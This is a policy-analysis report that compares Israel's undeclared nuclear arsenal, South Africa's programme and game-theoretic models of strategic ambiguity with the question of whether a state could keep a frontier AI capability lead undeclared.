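# Undeclared nuclear arsenals and hidden AI progress: how far the comparison holds

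## What nuclear opacity is and what concealing AI capability would mean

Nuclear opacity is a posture in which informed outsiders widely believe that a state has nuclear weapons, the state never acknowledges them, and other governments do not force it to. The main example is Israel, the only one of today's nine nuclear-armed states that has never openly admitted having the weapons. Its government has refused to discuss them through more than half a century of wars, leaks and changes of leadership. The Hebrew name for the practice is *amimut*.

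A government might want to treat its most advanced artificial intelligence the same way. It would let rivals suspect that its systems are well ahead of anything on the market, but admit nothing that could bring on an arms race, a demand for inspections or an attack. It is hard to judge by analogy alone whether this posture could last, because the nuclear version depends on several conditions holding at once, and people use the word "ambiguity" for arrangements that have little in common.

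### The original definition

The analyst Benjamin Frankel coined the term "opaque proliferation" in 1987. He and the historian Avner Cohen developed the idea in a 1990 journal article, "Opaque Nuclear Proliferation", which Choi (2017) summarises in *Opaque Nuclear Strategy*. The article takes the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme of the Second World War, as the model of visible proliferation and divides it into eight steps. The state builds a reactor and trains people, builds a plant to produce weapon-grade plutonium or uranium, learns to design and assemble a bomb, and then tests one and announces the test. Next it acquires the means of delivery, writes a doctrine, builds a substantial arsenal and deploys it under operating procedures. An opaque state pauses before the test and announcement, or skips them.

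In Choi's summary, opaque states share seven features:

- They conduct no nuclear tests.
- They deny having nuclear weapons.
- They make no direct nuclear threats against other countries.
- They have no military doctrine for nuclear weapons.
- They do not deploy the weapons.
- They allow no open debate on nuclear policy.
- They keep the nuclear programme disconnected from other national policies.

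This is an ideal type, and even Israel fits it only loosely. The clearest mismatch is over denial. In *Israel’s Nuclear Opacity/Exemption*, his 2019 statement to the British House of Lords, Cohen writes that Israel neither affirms nor denies possession. This matters in practice because a leaked document can expose a denial as a lie, while a refusal to answer makes no claim for the document to contradict.

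Cohen judges that a flash that an American satellite detected over the South Atlantic in September 1979 was apparently a low-yield Israeli test, though Washington said it could not scientifically confirm what the satellite had recorded. He also describes an Israeli force of missiles, aircraft and submarines that experts believe can carry nuclear weapons. If he is right on both counts, "no tests" and "no deployment" mean only that Israel has done neither in a form that other governments must officially recognise.

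The same reading explains Israel's one standing public statement on the matter, a pledge that it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Israel has never defined "introduce". In November 1968, while negotiating the purchase of American fighter aircraft, the Israeli ambassador Yitzhak Rabin suggested privately that the word meant a declaration or a test. On that interpretation, Israel can build any number of bombs without breaking the pledge, as long as they remain, in Cohen's words, "undeclared, untested, invisible".

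Disconnecting nuclear weapons from other national policies concerns how a government plans and has little to do with where it stores the bombs. In *Israel’s NC3 Profile*, Cohen (2019) traces Israel's disconnection to a closed meeting in 1962, where Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion decided that the army would remain a conventional force. The nuclear project became a national insurance policy under the prime minister's control, outside the ordinary military system. By Cohen's account, Israel has also insisted on keeping the nuclear cores physically separate from the missiles or aircraft that would carry them. A state could adopt either arrangement without the other.

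Cohen adds that opacity requires other states to take part, a condition missing from the list of seven. He calls Israeli opacity "symbiotic" and argues that Israel's own conduct would not have been enough to sustain it. The United States, which reached a secret understanding with Israel in 1969, and allies such as Britain chose not to ask about Israel's nuclear weapons.

### Secrecy, bluff, latency and "no comment"

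Several other postures produce the same silence from a government spokesman and work quite differently underneath.

Secrecy means keeping others from suspecting that a capability exists. Israel's nuclear programme began this way. In the late 1950s Ben-Gurion and Shimon Peres, the defence official who ran the project, kept it from the generals, almost all cabinet ministers and parliamentary oversight, and raised most of the early money outside the state budget. Ben-Gurion publicly acknowledged the reactor near the desert town of Dimona only in December 1960, and described it as a civilian facility. Opacity, unlike secrecy, can deter an enemy only if the enemy suspects there is a weapon to fear. For Choi, the basic puzzle of opacity is why some states hide what they have when deterrence seems to call for display.

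A bluffing state does the opposite and encourages belief in a capability it lacks. In the textbook case, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in the late 1950s that his factories were turning out long-range rockets like sausages, when the Soviet Union had only a handful ready to fire.

Outsiders can also overestimate a country's capability without being bluffed. *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* (Hymans, 2010) describes how this happened with American estimates of North Korea. In 1993 an intelligence estimate put the chance that the country already had one or two weapons at better than even. By 2002 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was telling Congress as a fact that it had them. North Korea's first test, in 2006, released probably less than one kiloton, far below what its makers must have wanted, and Hymans concludes that Washington had grossly overestimated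 the programme. One poor test cannot show how every other device would have performed, so it is safer to say that Washington overestimated the programme than that North Korea was unarmed. Hymans explains that analysts had begun to treat having enough plutonium for a bomb as having a bomb. Anyone who estimates a country's AI capability by counting its chips risks a similar error.

Nuclear latency is the condition of having the materials and skills to build a bomb without having built one. Mohamed ElBaradei, when he headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, called such countries "virtual" nuclear weapon states. The usual example is Japan, which can produce enough plutonium for a bomb and abides by its treaty commitments. Hymans points out, however, that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reserves the status of nuclear-weapon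 state for countries that "manufactured and exploded" a device before 1967. Neither Japan nor Israel therefore qualifies, though Israel is thought to have bombs and Japan is not.

A latent state has no weapon to hide and may benefit from publicity. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* cites a Yugoslav general, Kukoč, who warned that his country would acquire nuclear weapons if attacked. He added that the decision depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". The threat only worked if people heard it and believed that Yugoslavia could carry it out. An opaque state also wants others to believe in its strength, but it leaves them to infer it.

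"Neither confirm nor deny" is narrower than any of these. It is a rule that officials give the same refusal whether or not the thing exists or is present. The United States Navy applies it to its ships. Its stated policy is not to deploy nuclear weapons on surface ships, naval aircraft, attack submarines or guided-missile submarines, but it will not discuss whether any particular vessel has them aboard. Because the United States has openly declared its arsenal, the refusal conceals only where the weapons are. The Navy has to refuse for every ship, because if it issued a denial for each ship without nuclear weapons, its silence about another would amount to an admission.

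The refusal can damage relations with a government that insists on an answer. In the 1980s New Zealand closed its ports to nuclear-armed ships. Because the US Navy would not say which ships were armed, the rule in effect shut out the American fleet, and the United States suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand under the ANZUS alliance. Israel uses much the same wording about its whole arsenal and has mostly escaped such demands, so the wording cannot be what protects it.

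For the same reason, an observer would learn very little from an official "no comment" about AI. The government could be hiding a large lead, it could have nothing to show and prefer not to say so, or its officials could give that answer to every question about intelligence matters. To tell these apart, an observer would need to know what the state has, what its rivals believe, and whether anyone can make it answer.

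### Israel and South Africa

Israel began its weapons programme in earnest in the late 1950s, with French technical help. On the eve of the Six-Day War of 1967, its scientists improvised two or possibly three explosive devices, according to Cohen, who cites a well-placed but unnamed Israeli source. A senior officer, Yitzhak Ya'akov, later told Cohen that he had drawn up a plan to set one off in an empty part of the Sinai desert as a last-resort demonstration, but the order never came. By 1970 outsiders openly accepted that Israel had the capability, and after the technician Mordechai Vanunu talked to a British newspaper in 1986, a consensus formed that the arsenal was small but advanced. Estimates range from fewer than 100 warheads to 300. Within Israel the silence has legal force, and Cohen (2008), in *Israel*, describes military censors who require journalists to attribute any mention of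 the country's nuclear weapons to "foreign sources". He also warns that the core facts of his own history are tentative and in places speculative, a caution that applies to nearly everything written on the subject.

South Africa's policy looked similar on paper. In summer 1977, Soviet satellites found a nuclear test site that the country was preparing in the Kalahari desert. Under international pressure, the government covered the shafts with concrete and left. The following year, the defence minister P. W. Botha approved a three-phase strategy, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*. In the first phase, South Africa would neither acknowledge nor deny a nuclear capability. If outside forces threatened the country, it would carry out an underground test to convince the United States and others that the weapons were real,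 and so push them to intervene. South Africa completed six of seven planned devices. Its spokesmen said it could build such weapons but stayed "deliberately vague" about whether it had, according to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *South Africa comes clean*.

South Africa's government decided in 1990 to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and Waldo Stumpf of the Atomic Energy Corporation of South Africa writes that the work was complete before the country joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. The government dismantled the weapons in secret and, according to South African History Online, at first hoped never to admit that they had existed, but scrutiny from abroad made that impossible. On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told Parliament that the country had built the weapons and dismantled them. The next day the CIA's intelligence summary *South Africa* (1993) described the announcement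 as a bid to end international and domestic scrutiny. A month later the government had the speech circulated at the United Nations through the *Letter dated 22 April 1993 from the Permanent Representative of South Africa* (1993).

This was partly intended as an opaque strategy, but in effect it was closer to secrecy, because opacity requires outsiders to believe that the weapons exist. Choi notes that until the announcement other countries were not convinced that South Africa had nuclear weapons, or even sure that they should count it as a potential nuclear power. South Africa also had no protector willing to overlook its weapons program, and once inspectors and foreign governments began to press, it confessed within two years of joining the treaty. It had no arsenal left to protect by then, which must have made confessing easier, so its case cannot show how long an armed state could have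 held out under the same pressure. It does show that a government can refuse to confirm or deny that it has nuclear weapons and still not achieve opacity.

### What an AI developer has to hide

On the AI side, this comparison concerns frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached at the time. An unchanged model loses that status when a competitor trains a better one, whereas a working bomb from 1967 still counts as one regardless of what others have built since.

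The core of such a model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The weights start out random. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers, on human judgements and on problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reinforce whatever led to success. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model, but still needs suitable chips to run it.

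Three ingredients go into this: compute, data and research ideas. Compute is processing power, which in practice means buildings full of specialised chips. For the text-prediction stage a rough rule gives the amount:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of weights and D the number of pieces of text. The factor is six because each weight takes part in about two operations when the network makes a prediction and about four more when the program works out the correction. Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with published weights, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion pieces of text. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which Meta performed on some 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At two bytes per weight, the trained model takes up roughly 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

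Both nuclear weapons and AI models need large facilities to make a physically small product. Compute is the ingredient most like plutonium production because it is expensive, physical, and dependent on equipment that few firms can make. Weights resemble the finished weapon, except that a thief can copy them without removing the original. Research ideas have no good nuclear counterpart at the scale on which AI developers use them. A better training method can produce the same capability with a fraction of the compute, and it may consist of a few pages of code and the experience of the people who wrote it.

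Ownership also differs. Governments commissioned and controlled the bomb programmes, and Ben-Gurion ran Israel's from the prime minister's office. Private companies train most frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Some publish their models' weights, while others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so customers can use a model without having a copy of it.

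Every company also has models that it has not released. Some are unfinished, some are still going through safety tests, and some cost too much to offer at a price people would pay. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023, and for those seven months outsiders had no direct way to measure what the company had. Before release, staff can already use a model for programming and research, a practice called internal deployment. A company may decide to keep using a model this way and never release it, if it is worth more for in-house research than as a product.

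An undeclared lead is an advantage in AI capability that a state or its companies hold and do not disclose. Ordinary commercial confidentiality can create one without any government deciding to conceal anything, and the government may know as little about it as its rivals do. Opacity, by contrast, requires someone in authority who knows what the country has and declines to say. To match Israel's nuclear opacity, a state would have to build frontier models itself, or learn what its companies have and require them to keep it secret too.

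### Four things a state might conceal

"Hiding AI progress" can mean at least four things, and the difficulty varies a great deal between them.

A state could hide the existence of an AI project, including its laboratory, staff, budget and chips, much as Israel hid the Dimona reactor before 1960. This would require secrecy in the strict sense, and the secret would have to hold even if someone noticed a large building drawing a great deal of electricity.

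A government could admit that it has an AI project but hide how capable the models are. Israel does something close to this. It acknowledges having research reactors and nuclear fuel technology but doesn't say whether it ever completed a weapon. An AI developer could release one model and keep a much stronger one for itself. It would then be hiding the size of the gap between them, which might be a few months or years, and rivals' estimates could be roughly right or badly wrong. Opacity suits this kind of secret best, because outsiders could come to believe in a lead from circumstantial signs while officials declined to discuss it.

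Concealment could also cover one ability of a model whose general level is public. Suppose a model is unusually good at finding unknown flaws in widely used software. The developer can train the public version to refuse such work and keep an unrestricted version, or withhold the tools and instructions that bring the ability out. Disclosure may destroy the ability's value, because the software's owners will fix the flaws once they know that someone can find them. A state in this position would gain little from being suspected of having the ability. It would want secrecy, and would benefit from a reputation for having nothing special.

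Finally, a government could conceal how it uses its models. It might buy a commercial product under a published contract and still refuse to say whether the product sorts intercepted messages, plans military operations or helps to choose targets. The capability would be publicly known but its use would not, much as the US Navy declines to say whether a particular ship carries nuclear weapons. Armed forces and intelligence services already keep most of their operations secret in this way, so they would need no new doctrine to conceal their use of AI.

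A state can hide any one of these without hiding the others, and an argument that one kind of concealment is hopeless may not apply to the rest. For example, satellite photographs of a data centre reveal a project but give little evidence of a particular ability.

This report also examines, in turn, several ways in which AI supposedly differs from nuclear weapons. AI capability grows continuously, with no agreed threshold for a state to cross. It needs no explosive test. Companies sell it to the public, researchers carry it between employers, and it shows in products and published papers. Each of these claimed differences might make an Israeli-style posture impossible for AI, or might matter less than it seems. The nuclear side comes first, because the comparison depends on what has kept undeclared arsenals undeclared.

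## What has kept undeclared nuclear arsenals stable

Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons has lasted largely because the United States, the government best placed to break it, decided in 1969 to leave it alone. Much of the record of that decision comes from *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (National Security Archive, 2006), a collection of declassified American documents. *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) added more of the Pentagon's side of the argument. The silence also required Israelis to keep quiet and other governments to find it more convenient not to get an answer.

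### The 1969 understanding

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, American officials thought Israel either had a bomb or was very close to one. Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, had negotiated the sale of Phantom jets with Ambassador Rabin the previous November. Warnke rejected Rabin's narrow reading of Israel's pledge not to "introduce" nuclear weapons, and held that having all the physical parts of a weapon was enough to break the pledge. President Lyndon Johnson told Warnke to back off, and each government kept its own reading in the letters that closed the sale.

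Warnke then urged the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, to press Israel hard to stop, and most senior officials shared that aim. In April Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered a secret review. The State Department wanted to begin with persuasion and get tougher if Israel did not respond, while the Pentagon wanted to make demands from the outset. The most obvious way to apply pressure was to withhold the Phantoms, which Israel had bought but not yet received. David Packard, Laird's deputy, wrote on 14 July that failing to use pressure would involve the United States in "a conspiracy with Israel".

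Kissinger warned Nixon in a memorandum of 19 July, quoted in the History News Network's *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons*, that Israel was probably more likely than almost any other country to use its nuclear weapons. Yet he noted on a draft from about the same date that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". He still hoped that Israel would sign the NPT. If nothing could stop the programme, he thought, Washington might really want to keep Israel's possession from becoming "an established international fact". Burr and Cohen found no evidence of whether Nixon read that draft, but the policy he chose was close to it.

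Nixon refused to hold back the Phantoms, but two American officials still called Rabin in on 29 July and asked what "introduce" meant, whether Israel would sign the treaty and what it planned to do with its missiles. Rabin gave no answers and suggested leaving the matter to the two countries' leaders. Prime Minister Golda Meir met Nixon alone on 26 September, and neither country's national archives seem to hold any record of what they agreed. When American diplomats asked for the minutes, Kissinger wrote on the request that he had never seen them.

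Historians have had to infer the terms from later documents. Meir seems to have promised that Israel would not test a weapon, declare one or make its programme visible, and in return the White House stopped pressing Israel. In October Rabin finally answered the three questions. He said Israel would not become a nuclear power, would decide about the treaty after its election, and would not deploy strategic missiles before 1972. Kissinger saw that the wording would let the administration claim, for the record, that it had Israel's assurance. The following February Rabin told him that Israel did not intend to sign the treaty.

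The White House also ended the secret annual visits by American experts to Dimona, which had never been very thorough. After the last visit, in July 1969, team members complained that the Israelis had restricted them and that their own government would not support a real inspection. CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program confronts a new reality* (2026) cites an Israeli documentary for the claim that officials used to wall off the lift to the underground plutonium plant before the inspectors came.

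The arrangement was easy for both governments to keep, since Israel only had to refrain from a few conspicuous acts and the United States only had to stop asking. It also gave Washington a secret to protect. In 1975 a member of Congress asked the State Department what it knew about the Israeli programme. American intelligence was convinced that Israel had the bomb, but the department declined to say so, partly because officials feared that such a statement, if it leaked, "would have the effect of fact". From then on, an American admission would have raised awkward questions about how long Washington had known.

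### Silence inside Israel

Any Israeli minister or newspaper editor could have broken the silence, and the military censor is one reason that none has. The censor stops Israelis from stating facts about the arsenal on their own authority, and Israel's posture requires little more than that. Israelis can still read about the arsenal in their own press. In November 2026 the news site ynet published a detailed account under the headline "A new round building at Dimona" (ynet's *מבנה עגול חדש בדימונה* (2026)). It included satellite photographs, an estimate of about 90 warheads, the aircraft that probably carry them and a range of 4,000 kilometres for the upgraded Jericho missile. ynet could print all this because it attributed the details to American experts.

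Political agreement has probably mattered more than the censor. That agreement did not exist in the early 1960s. Yigal Allon and other security-minded politicians argued that an Israeli bomb would start a regional arms race, and a committee of scientists and intellectuals campaigned for a Middle East without nuclear weapons. After the October 1973 war, which Egypt and Syria began with a surprise attack, the defence minister Moshe Dayan argued instead for an open nuclear deterrent, which he thought would cost less than matching the Arab armies in conventional arms.

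Neither side won, and governments of left and right kept to the middle course. Menachem Begin had publicly called for a nuclear deterrent while in opposition, but he did not change the policy after becoming prime minister in 1977. Official reviews in 2002 and 2006 both endorsed it. Part of ambiguity's appeal must be that a government can still declare its weapons later or bargain them away, whereas it could hardly take back a declaration.

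It also helps that the weapons have no routine military role. Ben-Gurion's 1962 decision had kept them out of ordinary Israeli military planning, and the 1973 war tested that decision. Early in the war, Dayan reportedly urged the cabinet to prepare for nuclear use, or at least to signal that Israel was capable of it. Meir would not go that far, although Israel probably did ready some of its nuclear forces as a precaution. If generals had relied on nuclear weapons to stop every armoured advance, they would have needed exercises, a published doctrine and explicit threats, all of which would have made it harder to keep the arsenal undeclared. A weapon reserved for when the country faces destruction can go unmentioned for decades and lose little of its value.

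### Why other governments did not ask

Kissinger guessed that Arab leaders could choose not to respond if they only suspected that Israel had the bomb, but that after an announcement they would face demands at home for a matching weapon or a Soviet guarantee. This was why he worried about public knowledge. State Department officials made a similar guess in 1975, when they predicted "profoundly negative political repercussions" in the region.

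The evidence for this consists mostly of American and Israeli expectations, so it is weaker than the evidence about Washington. Israel's neighbours also haven't always kept quiet. Before the conference that extended the NPT in 1995, Egypt threatened to undermine the extension to pressure Israel. But Egypt wanted Israel to join the treaty and give up its weapons, and an Israeli admission without disarmament would have left Egypt worse off. It is plausible that Arab governments disliked the arsenal but still preferred that it stay unannounced.

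Washington also had practical reasons to leave Israel's arsenal undeclared. The United States could argue against new nuclear programmes elsewhere without having to defend an exception for Israel. According to CNN, acknowledging the arsenal might also trigger the kind of economic sanctions or arms embargo meant for countries that seek the bomb, while Israel receives nearly $4 billion a year in American military aid.

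Israel has used force to remain the region's only nuclear power, starting with its air strike on an Iraqi reactor in 1981. If an enemy had nuclear weapons, Israel would have a much stronger reason to show that it has an arsenal that could survive a first strike. Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly said in 2001 that if Iran got nuclear weapons, Israel would have to end its policy of ambiguity.

### Deterrence by doubt

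A state can deter an attack without convincing anyone that it is armed. Suppose that an attacker gains G if the target turns out to be unarmed and loses D if it turns out to be armed, and that staying at home brings neither gain nor loss. If p is the chance that the target is armed, attacking is worthwhile on average only when

$$(1-p)G - pD > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{G}{G+D}$$

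Suppose the attacker gains G = 10 if the target is unarmed and loses D = 90 if it is armed. The threshold is 10/(10 + 90), so the attacker holds back once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the target is armed. At 5%, an attack is worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5 on average, and at 20% it is worth 8 − 18 = −10. The threshold is low because the weapon is so destructive. If D were only 10, the attacker would go ahead at any chance below 50%.

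This calculation assumes that leaving an armed target alone does the attacker no harm. But the attacker might fear that the target will use the weapon later or give it to someone else. If the attacker counts that risk as a loss of L, the threshold rises to G/(G + D − L). With L = 50 it doubles to 20%. With L = 90 it reaches 100%, and doubt about whether the target is armed no longer deters an attack.

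Saddam Hussein's Iraq shows how ambiguity might deter one adversary and provoke another. Iraq had chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s but not by the end of the decade. When Saddam told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, he rejected a suggestion that Iraq remove all doubt, because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack. Leaving the doubt in place may have been a sensible way to deter a neighbour such as Iran, but it was disastrous with the United States, whose leaders feared that Iraq might pass such weapons to terrorists and invaded in 2003. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* formally models this predicament, with one adversary inclined to attack a weak country and another inclined to pre-empt one that is becoming strong. In the model, whether a country should stay ambiguous depends on how hawkish the two adversaries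 are and how good their intelligence is.

Israel now gains very little deterrence from doubt about whether it has nuclear weapons. Nearly every potential attacker already puts the probability close to 100%, so a public admission would barely change their calculations. Israel's silence is more useful for sparing other governments from having to react. Deterrence by doubt better suits a country in the early years of a nuclear programme, or one that has no weapon at all.

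### What refusing inspection does to arming

The calculation treats the chance that the target is armed as fixed. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) let the target choose whether to arm. Their model has a large country, known to have advanced weapons, and a small one that starts with none. The small country can invest in a weapons programme, which may fail, and the large country cannot see whether it has invested. The small country then decides whether to admit inspectors, who make no mistakes and cost almost nothing, and the large country decides whether to attack after that.

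In the model, neither government can be sure what type of leader the other has. The large country's leader may be a dove, a hawk, or an opportunist who would attack an unarmed country but not an armed one. The small country's leader is probably normal but may be "crazy", the model's term for a leader more likely to share weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons but cannot determine which type of leader controls them.

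Baliga and Sjöström prove that the model has one equilibrium with full disclosure and another with full ambiguity. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The small country always tries to arm under full disclosure, but under full ambiguity a normal leader sometimes refrains if the programme is expensive enough.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose that the small country would lose 100 in an attack if unarmed and 40 if armed, and that a weapons programme costs 12 and succeeds half the time. With inspections, others can see whether the country is armed, and the chance of attack is 50% if it is unarmed and 20% if it is armed. Weapons would therefore cut its expected loss from 50 to 8, a saving of 42. Since the programme succeeds only half the time, its expected benefit is 21. That is more than the programme's cost of 12, so the country tries to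 arm.

Without inspections, the large country cannot tell the difference, and the chance of attack is the same either way. Weapons still help in a war, but they no longer prevent one. If the chance of attack is 30%, they cut the expected loss from 30 to 12. An even chance of saving 18 is worth only 9, and the programme is not worth its price. In general, arming under ambiguity pays only when

$$q \times s \times v > k$$

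where q is the chance of attack, s the chance that the programme succeeds, v the value of the weapons in a war and k the cost of the programme. Of course, a country that was known never to arm would invite attack. In this example it ends up arming just often enough to keep the chance of attack at 40%, where 0.4 × 0.5 × 60 = 12 and it does equally well either way.

Ambiguity can last only if at least some armed countries also refuse inspection. If they always allowed it, refusing would reveal that a country had no weapons. In the model, an armed country refuses because showing its weapons might provoke an attack to remove them. The large country would see the disclosure as a sign of a crazy leader, who values the weapons more. If the large country did not fear such a leader enough, full disclosure would be the only stable outcome.

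Hawks and doves in the large country are never worse off under ambiguity than under inspections, because nothing the inspectors found would change what they do, and ambiguity makes the small country no more likely to arm. Opportunists would act on what inspectors found, so they gain from ambiguity only if it reduces the chance of arming by enough to make up for the lost information. If the programme is very expensive, the small country would not arm even under inspections, and the usual case for inspections is correct. If it is very cheap, the small country will probably arm either way. Ambiguity is better for every type of leader in the large country only when the programme's cost is between these extremes.

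The small country may do better or worse under ambiguity than with inspections. Ambiguity protects it when it is unarmed, but also leads some opportunists to attack it when it is armed, which they would not have done had they known. In the example above, the country's expected loss is 40 under ambiguity and 41 with inspections, ignoring the small cost of the inspection itself. Slightly different figures would reverse the order.

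The model depends heavily on the assumption that the large country cannot promise to spare a country it finds unarmed. If it could make and keep that promise, inspections would lose their main drawback. The model also leaves out prestige, which a government gains only from weapons that people know about.

Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from different assumptions. In their models, two states start with no private information, invest in military strength, and then bargain. If bargaining fails, they fight a costly war whose outcome depends on what each has built. Across a large class of such models, both states have reason to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

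The rough intuition is that if a rival were sure how strong a state was and always settled peacefully on that basis, the state could secretly build less, save the money and get the same settlement. The rival would expect this and stop trusting its estimate. Each side therefore has a reason to be unpredictable, and eventually one demands more than the other will accept.

The two results are compatible. Baliga and Sjöström compare a world with inspections to one without, and their model includes no bargaining that could break down. Meirowitz and Sartori explain why states become uncertain about each other's strength. The danger they describe should be greatest where small differences in strength change what each side can demand. This applies less to Israel, because an enemy deterred by 90 warheads would probably be deterred by 60.

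The effect of transparency also depends on when a rival can strike. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro describes joint work with Alexandre Debs in which full transparency always preserves peace, because a state that knows its rivals would strike its programme does not start one. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the large country cannot strike until the programme has succeeded or failed, so transparency encourages arming. Most real weapons programmes have several visible steps, a case they leave to future work.

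### What critics and defenders say

Critics inside Israel object most to the silence's effect on democratic government. In 1963 the philosopher Yeshayahu Leibowitz complained that the censor was protecting the government from its own people. Adam Raz made a narrower case in *The Routinization of Nuclear Ambiguity* (2016), published by the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv. Raz separates questions of fact, such as what Israel has, from questions of value, such as what policy it should follow. Ambiguity was originally meant to give neighbours less reason to seek the bomb, which required secrecy only about the facts. Officials have since extended the secrecy to almost anything connected with the nuclear project.

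Defenders can answer that secrecy about the facts still serves that purpose, and that Israelis have in practice argued about nuclear policy for decades. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants full disclosure, but it doesn't really answer Raz, who accepts ambiguity and lists subjects that Israelis could discuss without endangering it. Safety at an ageing reactor seems an obvious subject for such discussion.

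Other critics point to the double standard. The United States openly discusses the arsenals of Britain, France, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and it has gone to war partly to keep Iran from getting one. Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, defended the exception on practical grounds, telling CNN that an Israeli announcement could increase the pressure on other countries in the region to follow. He may well be right about an announcement from Israel, but it is less clear that acknowledgment by an American official would have the same effect, because foreign governments have believed the arsenal exists for fifty years.

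Another objection, a military one, is that a state cannot easily threaten to use a weapon it never mentions. The BESA Center (2026), an Israeli think tank, argues that Israel needs wider and more explicit nuclear deterrence against Iran and its proxies, and should therefore move promptly but gradually from deliberate ambiguity to "selective nuclear disclosure". The 1973 war gives the objection some support, because Egypt and Syria attacked Israel even though they had reason to think it had nuclear weapons.

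Defenders reply that the suspected weapons made the Arab states limit their aims in that war, a claim that is hard to prove or disprove. A declared arsenal might not have done better, since Britain's did not stop Argentina from invading the Falkland Islands in 1982. Israeli leaders can also use hints to remind enemies that the weapons exist. In 1960 an Israeli official told American diplomats that the construction site at Dimona was a textile factory, and in July 2026 Netanyahu joked in a speech about a "textile factory" meeting with the head of the country's atomic energy commission. Such hints are much less useful for telling an enemy, during a crisis, exactly which step would bring the weapons into use.

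### The pressure of 2026

This last problem became more urgent for Washington in 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. On 4 May, 30 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They asked what the administration knew about Israel's nuclear weapons and how it had planned for their possible use. They also wanted the administration to speak as openly about Israel as about other nuclear-armed states. Cohen called the letter a departure from a bipartisan norm and said people had not dared to do this before.

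The State Department replied on 1 June that its longstanding policy was not to comment on "specific platforms and postures", and referred the members to the Israeli government. Two days later the letter's organiser, Joaquin Castro of Texas, asked Rubio the question at a public hearing. Rubio answered that most of the world assesses that Israel has nuclear weapons, that Israel has never acknowledged it, and that American policy is not to discuss it that way either. He offered to say more in a classified setting.

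The pressure continued in November, when a CNN investigation quoted Castro as calling the American stance "reckless and dangerous" because the United States was fighting beside Israel without knowing when Israel might use a nuclear weapon. A State Department spokesman repeated the June formula almost word for word, and Netanyahu's office did not respond. On 10 November, Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists published a new estimate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* reports that they kept their 2021 figure of about 90 warheads and described substantial new building at Dimona, but cautioned that satellite images could not establish its purpose.

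So far the posture has held despite this pressure. Rubio was unusually frank, but he described what other people believe and did not give the American government's own assessment. The new estimate added little to what specialists already thought about the size of the arsenal, and no government changed its official line because of it. Outsiders have known the essentials for decades, and more detail does not by itself force anyone to act.

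The political protection is weakening, however. Members of Congress now publicly ask questions that their predecessors avoided, and a future administration might answer them. American military aid to Israel also looks less certain. CNN reports that President Donald Trump suggested in early November that the United States might stop it at the end of the year. If that happened, Washington would lose one of its means of influencing Israel, and both governments would have less to fear from laws that could cut off aid to an acknowledged nuclear power. An Iranian bomb could also give Israel a reason to reveal its arsenal.

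An undeclared AI capability would need to meet some version of the following conditions to last as Israel's arsenal has:

1. Outsiders have enough evidence to believe in the capability without any official confirmation.
2. There are a few conspicuous acts, such as a test or a declaration, that the state can avoid while keeping the capability.
3. The governments able to force an answer have their own reasons not to.
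4. Rivals can live with suspicion more easily than with an announcement, and do not fear the capability so much that they would attack on suspicion alone.
5. The people at home who know the facts stay quiet, because the law requires it or because they agree with the policy.
6. The capability keeps its value while the state holds it in reserve, without regular use or display.

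## A nuclear threshold and a continuous scale of AI capability

For more than half a century Israel has left one question unanswered: does it have nuclear weapons? A sceptic could argue from this, in three steps, that no state can do the same with AI:

1. Nuclear opacity works by leaving a single yes-or-no question unanswered.
2. AI capability poses no such question, because models improve by degrees and no step separates countries that "have" advanced AI from those that do not.
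3. A state with advanced AI therefore has no single thing to be opaque about.

Even if this is right, a government could still hide an AI project or a particular ability. But it couldn't copy Israel, which declines to admit one definite fact that nearly everyone believes. Both premises are weaker than they look, however, because nuclear capability also comes in degrees and someone might draw a line for AI in at least two places.

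### Where the nuclear line falls

In the early decades of the nuclear age, most people treated a country's first nuclear test as the threshold. Hymans explains that this marker worked well because a test is usually a public event on a particular day, it leaves officials little room for spin, and the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state depends on it. The marker is less satisfactory technically. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a prior test explosion of that design, although it had set off a plutonium device in New Mexico three weeks earlier. A test also doesn't amount to an arsenal. After its tests of May 1998, India still had at least a year's work to do before it could credibly claim a usable force.

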